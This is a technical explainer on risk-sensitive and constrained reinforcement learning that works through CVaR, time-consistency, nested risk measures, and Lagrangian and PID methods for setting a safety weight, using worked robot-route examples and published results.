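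The grids are favourable to VaR, though, because the large losses in risky rewards and at the trap happen a quarter of the time, well above the 10% level. If they happened 5% of the time, VaR could miss them, as it does on Short.

Théate and Ernst aim to maximize the expected return subject to a set limit on the probability that the return falls below some minimum. They acknowledge that maximizing U is not equivalent to this. For example, suppose the robot must keep the chance of a negative return below 0.5%. Only Long satisfies this, but with CVaR at the 10% level, Middle scores higher than Long for every α from 0 to 1. Théate and Ernst also do not prove that the algorithm converges.

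### When the best plan changes midway

A deeper problem appears when the agent makes more than one decision. Suppose the robot drives towards a gate that is open on 80 percent of trips. If the gate is open, the return is 10. If it is closed, the robot can take either a shortcut, which returns 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, or a detour, which always returns 5. There is no discounting.

The robot can compare the two plans before it sets out or when it finds the gate closed. The table uses CVaR at the 10% level and α = 0.5:

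| If the gate is closed | Mean from the start | CVaR from the start | U from the start | Mean at the closed gate | CVaR at the closed gate | U at the closed gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the shortcut | 9.6 | 6 | 7.8 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Take the detour | 9 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the start of the trip, planning to take the shortcut is better by every measure in the table. The robot fails only if the gate is closed and the shortcut then goes wrong, which happens on 4 percent of trips. Failures therefore make up 40 percent of the worst tenth of trips, which has an average return of 6. But once the robot finds the gate closed, the chance of failure rises to 20 percent, so the worst tenth of the remaining outcomes consists entirely of failures. CVaR and U now both favour the detour, and the robot abandons its original plan.

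A risk measure that rules out such reversals is time-consistent. Under Ruszczynski and Zhang's condition, if two plans have the same immediate cost and one is at least as good as the other from the next step on, whatever happens, that plan must also be at least as good now. CVaR breaks this condition here. The detour is better if the gate is closed and makes no difference if it is open, yet the plan to take it has a worse CVaR at the start. Exponential utility without discounting is time-consistent.

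An agent that maximizes U in each state takes the detour. Over many trips its mean return is 9, compared with 9.6 for the shortcut, and its CVaR is 5 instead of 6, so it does worse on both quantities that U combines. The detour may still be the right choice if a return of 0 means a wrecked robot, because it lowers the chance of a wreck from 4 percent to zero. But then the designer should have measured the chance of a wreck, because CVaR computed from the start of the trip is higher for the shortcut.

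The example follows one by Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*. They prove that choosing the action with the highest CVaR in each state, as Dabney and colleagues do, can fail to find the policy with the best CVaR of the total return. This can happen even when the best policy depends only on the current state, as it does at the gate. The rule may also fail to optimize a nested version of CVaR, which applies CVaR at every step.

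Once the rule has settled, it ensures only that each action is the best by U for the return still to come, given how the agent will act later. That is enough when there is only one decision, as with the three routes, and may be enough when only one decision in an episode is risky. But in the gate example, the robot could improve its score from the start only by committing in advance to an action that will no longer be the best by U when the time comes to take it.

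### What dynamic programming can optimize

Marthe and colleagues show that a better update can't solve this for an agent that decides from the current state and the full distribution of future returns. They consider problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, and criteria that change only slightly when the distribution changes slightly. The mean and exponential utility are the only such criteria that dynamic programming can always optimize exactly.

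They derive this from two properties that any such criterion must have. The first is independence, which means that if one gamble is better than another, it must remain better when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. CVaR violates independence. It ranks the detour above the shortcut at a closed gate, but reverses that ranking when each option is mixed with an 80 percent chance of a guaranteed return of 10. Quantiles, and therefore VaR, also violate independence.

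The second property is that adding the same constant to every return must not reverse a preference. Ranking routes by the probability of collecting at least 10 violates this. With nothing collected so far, the shortcut ranks higher because it reaches 10 with probability 0.8 and the detour never does. With 5 already collected, the detour ranks higher because it is certain to reach 10, while the shortcut's probability is still 0.8.

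Learning a distribution therefore lets the agent measure many kinds of risk, but doesn't by itself enable it to minimize them. Lim and Malik's examples show that sampling quantiles unevenly doesn't, in general, produce policies that maximize the corresponding risk measure, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes it as a way to do so. Marthe and colleagues add that agents using such measures sometimes earn a higher average return or learn faster, which may be because the measure changes how they explore.

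### Keeping track of the running return

One repair is to give the agent more information about the past. In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott showed how to optimize the CVaR of the total return by adding the return collected so far to the state. Their method relies on another way of writing CVaR:

CVaR = max_x { x − (1/ρ) E[max(x − Z, 0)] }

Here x is a threshold, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. For a fixed threshold, the agent only has to minimize this average. It is an ordinary expected value, so dynamic programming works as long as the agent tracks how much of the threshold it has already covered.

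With a threshold of 10, the shortcut at the closed gate has an average shortfall of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the detour has a shortfall of 5, so the robot takes the shortcut. Measured from the start, this plan falls short by 10 on 4 percent of trips, for an average shortfall of 0.4. The formula then gives 10 − (1/0.1) × 0.4 = 6, the correct CVaR. If the robot had already collected 5 on the way, it would need only 5 more. The detour would then have no shortfall and the shortcut an average shortfall of 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the robot would take the detour. The best action at the gate therefore depends on how much the robot has already collected.

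The designer also has to find the right threshold. Lim and Malik describe an iterative process that finds the best policy for one threshold, resets the threshold to that policy's VaR, and repeats. This process can get stuck. If the threshold starts at 5, the robot prefers the detour, which has a 10% VaR of 5, so the threshold stays there and the robot gets a CVaR of 5 instead of 6. Trying several starting thresholds avoids the problem here.

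The larger problem is the amount of data needed, because the running return can take many values and an agent may have to experience the same situation at many of them before it learns what to do. Lim and Malik reduce the data needed by storing one return distribution for each state and action, whatever the threshold, and using the threshold only to choose actions. After each reward r, the agent replaces the threshold x with (x − r)/γ. Lim and Malik prove that the correct distribution is a fixed point of their update under certain conditions, including that the best policy depends only on the current state, but they do not prove that the agent will reach it.

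Lim and Malik's first experiment shows why the running return matters. An agent chooses three times in a row between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Good and bad luck partly cancel over three steps, so taking the noisier reward every time is best at CVaR levels above about 63%. But an agent that considers only future rewards chooses the steadier one at the last step for any level below about 83%. Lim and Malik's agent did better than the greedy CVaR rule at every level they tested.

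Lim and Malik also trained agents to decide when to exercise stock options, and tested them on the share prices of ten large American companies from 2016 to 2019. Their method again had a better CVaR than the greedy rule, especially at low levels. In Asterix, after 30 million training steps, the greedy rule did worse than ordinary learning in both mean and CVaR, whereas Dabney and colleagues had found an improvement in the same game. However, Lim and Malik measured the discounted return, which gives more weight to early play, and they warn that longer training might change the result.

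Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues provide the most general theory of this approach in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025). They call the running total the "stock" and prove that dynamic programming over distributions can optimize many more criteria when the state includes it. In problems with a fixed number of steps, the method works for any criterion that never reverses a preference when the agent mixes outcomes across starting states or rescales them by the discount rate, and both conditions are necessary. CVaR itself doesn't satisfy them, but its shortfall form does, so the method can optimize CVaR through that form.

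For discounted problems without a fixed end, their proof also requires the criterion to change smoothly with the return. They show what can go wrong otherwise with an agent that maximizes the probability of a positive return. At each step, it can either collect a reward of 1 and stop, or wait. Waiting one more step never lowers that probability, because the agent can still collect the reward later, so an agent that breaks ties in favour of waiting never collects anything.

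The stock also makes an agent easier to adjust after training. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained one agent to play the Atari game Pong and got it to aim for different final scores by changing only the stock it started with.

### Keeping track of the risk level

Another approach tracks the risk level instead of the return. At the start, the robot's objective covers the worst 10 percent of trips. The gate is closed on 20 percent of trips, so if all the bad trips are among those, they make up the worst 50 percent of closed-gate trips. At that level, the shortcut has a CVaR of 6 and the detour 5, so the robot keeps to its original plan. A level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to divide into a manageable number of values than a running return.

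Chow and colleagues proposed a dynamic programming method of this kind in 2015, and many later papers adopted it. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that the method can give the wrong answer no matter how finely the designer divides the levels.

In their counterexample, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and is meant to maximize CVaR, here the average return over the worst half of outcomes. In the first state, it can accept a gamble that yields 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise, or decline and get 0. In the second state, it gets 10. Accepting the gamble gives a CVaR of −14 and declining gives 0, so the best possible CVaR is 0. But the method computes a CVaR of 4, which no policy can achieve.

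The method correctly computes the CVaR of a fixed policy by finding the most damaging division of the worst half of outcomes between the two states. But when it is used to find the best policy, the result is calculated as if the agent could choose its action after seeing the division. Declining does worst when all the weight is on the first state, but for that division the calculation has the agent accept the gamble, which averages 40. A real agent has to commit to a policy first, and each policy then faces the division that is worst for it.

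Hau and colleagues find that a similar published method for EVaR fails even for a fixed policy. They give a correct version for that case, but it also fails when used to find the best policy. For VaR, they prove that tracking the risk level finds the best policy. Their results don't affect methods that track the running return. They also don't affect the EVaR method by Su and colleagues, which searches over values of β and doesn't divide risk levels between states.

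### Applying the risk measure at every step

The designer can also change the objective to one that ordinary dynamic programming can handle. A nested risk measure, also called a Markov risk measure when it depends only on the current state, applies the measure at each step to the next reward plus the risk-adjusted value of the next state:

V(s) = max_a CVaR[R + γV(S′)]

Ruszczynski and Zhang explain that a time-consistent measure must have this recursive form if it also meets some basic conditions, such as never rating a plan with higher costs as less risky. The best policy then depends only on the current state and the number of steps left, and the agent has no reason to abandon its plan. At the closed gate, the robot values the shortcut at 0 and the detour at 5. From the start, it expects 5 with probability 0.2 and 10 otherwise, so the nested CVaR at the 10% level is 5. It plans to take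 the detour if the gate is closed, and it still prefers the detour when it gets there.

However, the nested value can be lower or higher than the CVaR of the total return. Suppose the detour is closed for repairs, so the robot must take the shortcut whenever the gate is closed. Its nested CVaR from the start is then 0, because the worst tenth of gate outcomes are all closures and the worst tenth of shortcut outcomes are all failures. Yet the robot fails on only 4 percent of trips, and the ordinary CVaR is 6. A robot using nested CVaR would still choose a different route with a certain return of 1 if it were available.

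The nested value can also be too high. Suppose a robot has an equal chance of being sent down each of two paths. One always returns 5, and the other returns 10 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise. Each path has a CVaR of 5 at the 10% level, so the nested value is also 5. But over all trips, 2.5% return 0 and 50% return 5, so the worst tenth averages only 3.75. Lim and Malik show with similar examples that nested CVaR can be overly conservative or overly optimistic, so a designer can't rely on it as a cautious estimate.

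Nested measures are also hard to estimate from experience, because the agent must judge the tail of the next step's outcomes separately in every state. Ruszczynski and Zhang address this with mini-batch measures. In the simplest one, the agent draws a small batch of possible next states and takes the worst, and the risk is the average result over many batches. With two draws on Short, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, so Short's value is 10 − 20 × 0.0975 = 8.05. Middle is worth about 8.13 and Long 4, so the agent takes Middle.

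Each small batch gives an unbiased estimate of this measure, which makes learning practical. But the measure is only mildly cautious. With two draws, the shortcut has a value of 6.4 when the gate is closed, so the robot would choose it over the detour. More draws make the agent more cautious, but they also raise the already high upper bound on how much it loses while learning. The method also needs several samples of what follows the same state and action, which are easy to get in a simulator but usually impossible to get with a robot in the field.

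## Setting the weight between value and safety

In most of the methods described so far, the designer chooses how cautious the agent should be. In the score Q(s,a) − λ × risk(s,a), that means choosing λ. The designer can fix λ in advance, change it on a schedule, or let the agent adjust it to meet a limit on risk.

### What a given weight means

If risk(s,a) is the probability of a fall, λ is the amount of return the agent would give up to avoid one certain fall. At λ = 100, it gives up 1 unit of return to lower the chance of a fall by one percentage point. The three routes then have these scores:

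- Short: 9 − 0.05λ
- Middle: 8.315 − 0.01λ
- Long: 4

Short and Middle tie at λ ≈ 17.1, where 0.04λ = 0.685. Middle and Long tie at λ = 431.5, where 0.01λ = 4.315. The agent takes Short below 17.1, Middle between the two thresholds and Long above 431.5. Increasing λ from 15 to 20 therefore changes the agent's choice, but increasing it further to 400 does not.

These thresholds depend on the units of the rewards. Suppose an engineer multiplies every reward by 10. An agent that ranks the routes by Q alone behaves as before. But the chance of a fall stays the same, so the risk term counts for only a tenth as much against the larger values:

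| Rewards | Short gives way to Middle at | Middle gives way to Long at | Route at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 10 | 1.7 | 43.2 | Long |
| Original | 17.1 | 431.5 | Middle |
| Multiplied by 10 | 171 | 4,315 | Short |

The agent becomes bolder or more cautious even though λ is unchanged. Changing the discount factor γ can have the same effect. With a reward of 1 at every step, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the value from 10 to 100, while a safety measure expressed as a probability can never exceed 1.

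Other risk measures, such as standard deviation and the gap between mean and CVaR, grow in proportion to the rewards, so the same λ gives the same trade-off at any reward scale. Variance grows with the square of the rewards, so multiplying them by 10 makes the risk penalty ten times as large relative to the value. Law's experiments used rewards between −1 and 1, which kept the values on roughly the same scale as their risk measure. With rewards in the hundreds, the same p of 0.6 would have had almost no effect.

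Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, remove this dependence for agents trained with policy gradients. Before each update, they rescale the cost gradient to the same size as the return gradient, so that at λ = 1 the two have equal influence whatever their units. They tested this by training a simulated robot with its rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Learning was almost identical in all three cases with the rescaling, but differed dramatically without it. The drawback is that λ no longer sets a fixed amount of return per unit of cost, so a designer who knows how much return they would give up to avoid a fall can't enter that figure directly.

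### Searching for the boldest policy within a risk limit

It is often easier to say how often a robot may fall than how much return a fall is worth. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm starts from a permitted probability of reaching an error state and searches for the weight. The agent keeps one table for value and another for risk, and updates both after each step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a*) − Q(s,a)]

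risk(s,a) ← risk(s,a) + α[c + risk(s′,a*) − risk(s,a)]

Here c is 1 if the step ends in an error state and 0 otherwise, and the terms for the next action are zero once the episode is over. The risk update is a sampled version of a Bellman equation, risk(s,a) = E[c + risk(s′,a*)], which adds the chance of an error now to the chance of one later. The action a* is the one in s′ with the highest

ξQ(s′,b) − risk(s′,b)

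and the agent breaks ties in favour of the higher Q. Because both updates use the same a*, the two tables describe the same future behaviour. The number ξ weights the value instead of the risk, so it corresponds to λ = 1/ξ. The search has three steps:

1. Set ξ to 0 and learn until the policy settles. The agent now minimizes risk and ignores value. If even this policy exceeds the permitted risk, the limit is probably out of reach.
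2. Raise ξ slightly and go on learning from the existing tables.
3. Repeat until the risk in one of the states that matter exceeds the limit, then keep the last policy that met it.

On the three routes with a limit of 2 percent, the agent takes Long until ξ reaches 0.0023, then Middle until ξ reaches about 0.058. Above that, it switches to Short, which exceeds the limit, so the search returns Middle. But if each step raised ξ by 0.1, the agent would switch from Long to Short, and the search would return Long.

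Geibel and Wysotzki first ran the search on their six-by-six grid with a risk limit of 0.13 for every state outside the error states. The minimum-risk policy had a mean value of 0.442 over the starting states, and the only states above the limit were the 11 error states, whose risk is 1 by definition. From one cell, this policy headed for the more distant goal because the nearer one lay beside the error states. The maximum-value policy, at ξ = 4, had a mean value of 0.46 and 13 unsafe states, which were the error states and two cells next to them. The search stopped at ξ = 0.64 with 11 unsafe states and a policy partway between the other two. The algorithm worked as intended, but ignoring risk altogether raised the mean value by only 0.018, so this grid could not show much benefit from finding the right weight.

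The feed tank is a harder test. The agent sets the outflow at each of 16 time steps, choosing from 21 values, while the average inflow starts at 1.8, drops to 0.2 and then climbs back to 1.2. In 2002, Li and colleagues had solved the same problem with an optimization method that relied on linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows. Geibel and Wysotzki's method needs neither. They trained one agent that could see the tank level and one that had to fix all its outflows in advance, and averaged the results over ten training runs. The table gives the total squared deviation from the ideal outflow, so lower is better:

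| Method | Permitted risk 20% | Permitted risk 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Agent that sees the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |
| Agent with outflows fixed in advance | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The agent that saw the tank level did best at both limits, but it had information that Li and colleagues' plan did not use. The fairer comparison is with the other agent, which did better than their plan at the 20 percent limit and worse at the 10 percent limit.

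In another version, the agent also had to keep the concentrations of two substances within bounds, and the inflow concentrations had a two-peaked distribution instead of a normal one. The lowest risk the agent reached was 6.2 percent, so a designer who wanted a limit of 5 percent would have learned at ξ = 0 that this agent couldn't meet it. Geibel and Wysotzki expect that more information, such as the inflow rates, would lower the risk.

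They also ran Mihatsch and Neuneier's reweighted errors on the simpler tank. The agent kept the outflow at 0.8 for every κ, as one would expect when the rewards don't reflect the danger. With their own method, both risk and value generally rose with ξ, but unevenly. They found it better to compare all the policies that met the risk limit and choose the one with the highest value than to take the largest ξ that met it.

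### The weight as a penalty for errors

If the agent discounts value and risk at the same rate, Geibel and Wysotzki's combination is equivalent to an ordinary penalty. Write rₜ for the reward at step t and cₜ for the error signal. The weighted score of a policy is then

ξE[Σ γᵗrₜ] − E[Σ γᵗcₜ] = ξE[Σ γᵗ(rₜ − cₜ/ξ)]

Dividing by ξ doesn't change which policy scores highest, as long as ξ is above zero. So the best policy is the same as it would be with the original rewards and an extra penalty of λ = 1/ξ for entering an error state. For the three routes, λ = 17.1 has the same effect as lowering the return of a fall from −10 to −27.1.

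Ordinary Q-learning with that penalty would find the same policy using one table, but the search's stopping rule requires the second table.

The equivalence no longer holds if the agent discounts the return but not the risk. When the agent plans t steps ahead, it multiplies the later value by γᵗ but leaves the risk unchanged, as if the safety weight were λ/γᵗ. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 10, a robot at the start of the three routes takes Short. A robot 22 steps away has an effective weight of about 100, so it plans to take Middle but changes its plan on the way, much like the robot at the closed gate.

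In such problems, no fixed policy may be best from every state, and the updates can keep switching between policies. Geibel and Wysotzki conjecture that learning still converges, perhaps to a suboptimal policy, if the agent can never return to a state it has left. They warn that it may otherwise oscillate. The policy did settle in their grid, where the agent could return to earlier states, but they attribute this to the shrinking step size, which would eventually stop almost any policy from changing.

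Convergence is easier to guarantee without discounting. For example, it is enough that every policy eventually ends the episode, which is true in the tank because episodes last at most 16 steps. But this guarantee applies to values stored in tables, and the tank agents used neural networks.

Discounting the risk as well restores the guarantee for tabular learning but underestimates distant dangers. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore suggest learning with the discounted risk and checking an undiscounted estimate against the limit. On the grid, this produced the same policy as before.

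### Letting the measured cost set the weight

Geibel and Wysotzki's search has to wait for the policy to settle after every change of ξ. Many later methods adjust the weight while the policy is still learning. They treat the task as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximizes its return while an expected cost C, such as the number of collisions per episode, stays at or below a limit d. The agent tries to maximize

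return − λ(C − d)

The weight λ is now a Lagrange multiplier, and it changes after each batch of episodes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here η is a step size. The weight rises when the measured cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it, but never drops below zero. Since λd is the same for every policy, λ is still the amount of return the agent would give up to avoid one unit of cost.

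SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a software library, gives an example with a limit of 25, a step size of 0.035 and a starting weight of 0.001. If the first measured cost is 50, the rule above gives

λ = 0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876

If the next measured cost is 20, the weight comes down again:

λ = 0.876 + 0.035 × (20 − 25) = 0.701

The library also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, which gives the return a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). Stooke and colleagues do the same because a large λ would otherwise change the policy too much in one update.

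In the robot example, the cost is the chance of a fall, the limit is 2 percent, the step size is 100 and the weight λ starts at 0. The robot takes Short, whose 5 percent fall rate raises λ by 3 at each update. After six updates λ is 18, and the robot switches to Middle. The fall rate is now 1 percent, so λ drops by 1 to 17, and the robot goes back to Short. From then on, it alternates between one batch of trips on Short and three on Middle.

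Over the whole cycle, the robot falls on exactly 2 percent of trips, and this mix of the two routes gives the highest expected return within the limit. But every fourth batch breaks the limit, and the final policy depends on when training stops.

### Why the weight overshoots

A real agent takes time to respond to a new weight, which makes the swings much larger. Suppose the robot takes five more updates to switch routes after the better route changes. It then stays on Short until λ reaches 33 and on Middle until λ falls to 12. Each cycle now has seven batches in a row on Short and 21 on Middle. The average fall rate is still 2 percent, but the robot exceeds the limit for long stretches.

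Stooke and colleagues use control theory to explain why the cost oscillates around its limit. The standard rule is integral control, meaning that λ is a running total of past violations. When the cost falls to the limit, λ is at its highest, so it keeps pushing the cost down. λ shrinks only while the cost is below the limit, and it is still shrinking when the cost starts to rise again.

One response is to change λ slowly. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) update the value estimates fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest of all, and their convergence proof depends on this order. The policy can then adjust to one weight before the weight changes again. But as Stooke and colleagues point out, if λ changes slowly, training may also pass through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

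In Stooke and colleagues' tests with a simulated four-legged robot, raising the step size shortened the oscillations and eventually removed them, but it also lowered the return. With larger steps, the weight jumped between extremes from one update to the next, leaving the robot little chance to learn its task.

### Damping the updates

Stooke and colleagues' solution adds two terms to the running total, giving what engineers call PID control (proportional, integral and derivative):

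λ = max(0, K_P(C − d) + K_I × total + K_D × rise)

The total is the accumulated violation, which can't go below zero. The rise is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost has fallen. The designer chooses K_P, K_I and K_D. The proportional term responds to the current violation and disappears once the cost is back at the limit. The derivative term responds to a rising cost even before the cost reaches the limit.

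For example, let the limit be 25, the latest cost 50, the previous cost 40 and the running total 100, with K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1. The weight is 2.5 + 1 + 1 = 4.5. If the cost then drops to 25, the weight drops to 1 at once. A rule that had reached 4.5 through the running total alone would still be at 4.5.

In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept the return high over a wide range of K_I. The derivative term stopped the cost from overshooting the limit in the task they used to demonstrate it. The running total is still needed because without it the penalty would disappear whenever the cost met the limit, and the cost would drift up again.

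When the limit is tight and the first policy is very unsafe, the total of past violations is a problem because it grows large before the agent has learned anything. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the total with a weighted average of past violations. If the violation is 25 for ten updates in a row, the total reaches 250, while an average that moves a tenth of the way each time reaches only about 16. But the average fades to zero once the violations stop, so if the agent needs a lasting penalty to stay within the limit, the cost must settle somewhat above the limit.

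Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, explain why the proportional term works by proving that using it together with the total is equivalent to an older technique that adds a penalty on the square of the violation. The two methods produce the same sequence of solutions when constraints must hold exactly, and converge to the same set of solutions for limits of the kind used here. A larger proportional term damps the oscillations more but can make the problem numerically harder to solve.

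The result applies when the learner takes a single gradient step between weight changes. Reinforcement learning agents commonly take many, so the result is a good reason to use the proportional term with them but is not guaranteed to hold.

Two methods from 2026 refine the correction further. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) temporarily adds an amount to λ that depends on how sensitive the cost is to changes in the policy. If the aim is to remove half of a violation of 10, the extra weight is 1.25 when the cost's gradient has length 2 and 0.2 when it has length 5. A steeper cost needs less extra weight, and adding more might overshoot. The extra weight vanishes once the agent is within the limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates the combined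 effect of all disturbances on the cost and compensates for it. The standard and PID rules are special cases of this controller, which reduced oscillation in simulation.

### Fixed weights, schedules and automatic adjustment

A fixed weight is simple and doesn't change the objective while the agent learns, but a weight that works well for one task can be useless for another. Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots to move forward while using no more than 25 percent of their motors' torque on average. A fixed weight of 0.1 kept the Ant robot within the limit with a modest loss of reward. The same weight left HalfCheetah with a reward of about zero, compared with about 1,550 when the weight was adjusted automatically. On Swimmer, it failed to bring the torque below the limit.

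The automatically adjusted weight kept three robots within the limit and the other three within two percentage points of it. But it did badly on Walker2d, where an agent with no penalty met the limit anyway and earned more than five times as much reward. Tessler and colleagues tried only four fixed weights (0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100), so a carefully tuned one might have matched the automatic method on each robot.

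Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) did that tuning in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They tried 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on eight tasks, with ten random seeds each, for a total of 2,000 training runs. They then compared the best fixed weight for each cost limit with the standard rule and with a PID rule that had no derivative term. No method was consistently best. The best weight depended on both the task and the limit, because the return an agent gains from a slightly looser limit can vary greatly within one task.

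The three routes show the same effect. λ settles around 17.1 when the limit is between 1 and 5 percent, and around 431.5 when it is above 0 but below 1 percent. Each value is the return the robot would gain per unit of extra permitted risk. A designer who tightens the limit from 2 percent to 0.5 percent therefore needs a weight about 25 times as large, which would be hard to guess.

Spoor and colleagues tested the PID rule at only one setting, so it might do better with tuning. Their results also varied widely between seeds, and a method that met the limit on average could still exceed it in individual runs. They ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

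A schedule changes the weight according to a plan made in advance. It can start with a high weight on safety and lower it, as Gehring and Precup suggest and as Geibel and Wysotzki's search does in effect. This suits a robot that must avoid early accidents. But Tessler and colleagues warn that under a large early penalty, an agent may concentrate on the constraint, ignore the reward and get stuck with a poor policy. Starting with a low weight and raising it lets the agent learn the task first, but leads to more accidents early on.

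The squared-penalty technique that Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien analyse often uses a schedule in which the penalty grows whenever violations have not shrunk enough since the last check. The 2019 paper *Value constrained model-free continuous control* gets a similar effect by swapping the objective and the constraint, so that the agent minimizes a cost subject to a minimum level of success. The multiplier, which here favours success, grows while the agent is below that level, so the agent learns the task first and reduces its costs later.

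Designers can also schedule the step size. Tessler and colleagues repeatedly multiplied theirs by 1 − 10⁻⁹ to avoid oscillation. This lowers the step size by at most 0.1 percent over a million training steps, so the decay can't have affected their method's behavior much.

Unlike a schedule, automatic adjustment responds to what the agent is doing, but the designer still has to choose some settings. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the OmniSafe software library, warns that the method is sensitive to the starting weight and the step size. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too small, it may break the limit.

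Kwon and colleagues had to test a range of fixed weights in each environment before they could run their automatic method. They capped the weight λ at the largest tested value that kept the final return above 75 percent of its unpenalized level. This cap ranged from 1 to 30 across five environments. The automatically adjusted weight peaked early, on average at between a quarter and a half of the cap, then slowly declined.

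### Tuned penalties or stated limits

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that designers should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. They write about deep learning in general, but three of their arguments are relevant to the safety weight.

They argue mathematically that there may be no weight that gives the right answer. Their example minimizes cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x being at most some limit. If the limit is 0.5, the solution is x = π/6. But minimizing cos x + λ sin x, where λ is the weight, always gives an endpoint. If λ is below 1, the result is π/2, which breaks the limit, and if λ is above 1, it is 0, which is stricter than necessary. Adjusting λ with enough damping finds the solution, while the standard rule without damping does not converge.

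The same can happen with the routes. Suppose Middle were so slow that its expected return was only 4.8. It would be the best single route at a risk limit of 2 percent, but the robot would not choose it at any weight. The robot would take Short for λ below 100 and Long for λ above 100.

In reinforcement learning, though, the agent can also mix policies at random. If the robot took Short on 40 percent of trips and Long on the rest, it would fall on 2 percent of trips and average 6, which is better than Middle. At λ = 100, Short and Long tie, so this mixture is among the policies with the highest score. The right weight therefore exists, and Spoor and colleagues note that theorists have proved this for constrained reinforcement learning in general. But at that weight, taking Short on 10 or 90 percent of trips would score just as high as taking it on 40 percent, so the designer still needs the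 limit to choose the right mixture.

Ramirez and colleagues make the practical argument that fixed penalties take more tuning than constrained methods. Searching for a fixed penalty that would train a neural network with half its connections removed took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can do it in one. They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent. None of the 20 fixed penalty weights they tried, spanning six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target. When they used an adjustable multiplier instead, 15 of the same 20 numbers worked as step sizes for adjusting it. The multiplier version reached 84 percent accuracy, compared with 74 percent for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target, and took about 5 percent longer to train.

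They concede that a finer search might well have found a suitable penalty between 1 and 2.15. The classifier's constraint was also much easier to measure than an agent's accident rate, which can change with every update and takes many episodes to estimate. Given OmniSafe's warning about step sizes, the advantage is probably smaller in reinforcement learning.

Their remaining argument is about accountability and doesn't depend on how well either method performs. Anyone can check whether a limit of one fall in a hundred trips is met, and relaxing that limit is a visible decision. Lowering λ from 20 to 15 also relaxes the safety requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

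Ramirez and colleagues also give reasons to use penalties. Some quantities, such as smooth movement or low energy use, are preferences with no natural threshold, so a limit would impose a sharp cutoff that the problem doesn't have. A fixed penalty works with ordinary training software and often gives acceptable results. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and damping this instability adds settings to tune. A policy that meets a limit in training may also break it in use, although a penalty doesn't protect against that any better.

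Penalties have a further advantage when the designer knows how much damage an accident does. Suppose each fall does damage worth 100 units of return beyond what the rewards already count. The right weight is then 100, and the robot should always take Middle, for a net return of 7.3 per trip. With a limit of 2 percent instead, a robot that maximizes its return will take Short on a quarter of its trips, which brings its risk up to the limit. Its net return after the damage is 6.5 per trip, lower than with the penalty, because it has no reason to be safer than the limit requires.

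## When a safety limit must hold

A risk-adjusted utility makes accidents rarer but does not cap how often they happen. García and Fernández observe that methods such as Law's "only introduce a bias in the exploration process". Constrained methods, by contrast, must meet every limit the designer sets, although a limit may allow a fixed probability of violation.

Suppose the safety weight λ is 100, so the robot takes Middle and falls on 1 percent of its trips. The operator now adds a bonus of 4 to every trip along Short. Short's score rises to 13 − 5 = 8 while Middle's stays at about 7.3, so the robot switches to Short and falls five times as often, even though the operator still gives falls the same weight. A hard constraint would keep the fall rate at or below 2 percent, however large the bonus.

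### What a limit can apply to

Let C be the total cost of one run, such as the number of times a robot scrapes a wall. There are four main ways to limit it:

- Expected cost: the average of C is at most d.
- Probability of violation: C exceeds d on at most a fraction ρ of runs.
- Tail cost: the average of C over the worst fraction ρ of runs, which is its CVaR, is at most d.
- Every run: C exceeds d with probability 0.

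The table applies all four to five robots, with d = 10 and ρ = 10 percent:

| Cost per run | Average at most 10 | Above 10 on at most 10% of runs | CVaR at most 10 | Never above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 on half of runs, otherwise 0 | Yes (7.5) | No (50%) | No (15) | No |
| 1,000 on 5% of runs, otherwise 0 | No (50) | Yes (5%) | No (500) | No |
| 100 on 5% of runs, otherwise 0 | Yes (5) | Yes (5%) | No (50) | No |
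| 20 on 2% of runs, otherwise 5 | Yes (5.3) | Yes (2%) | Yes (8) | No |
| Always 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

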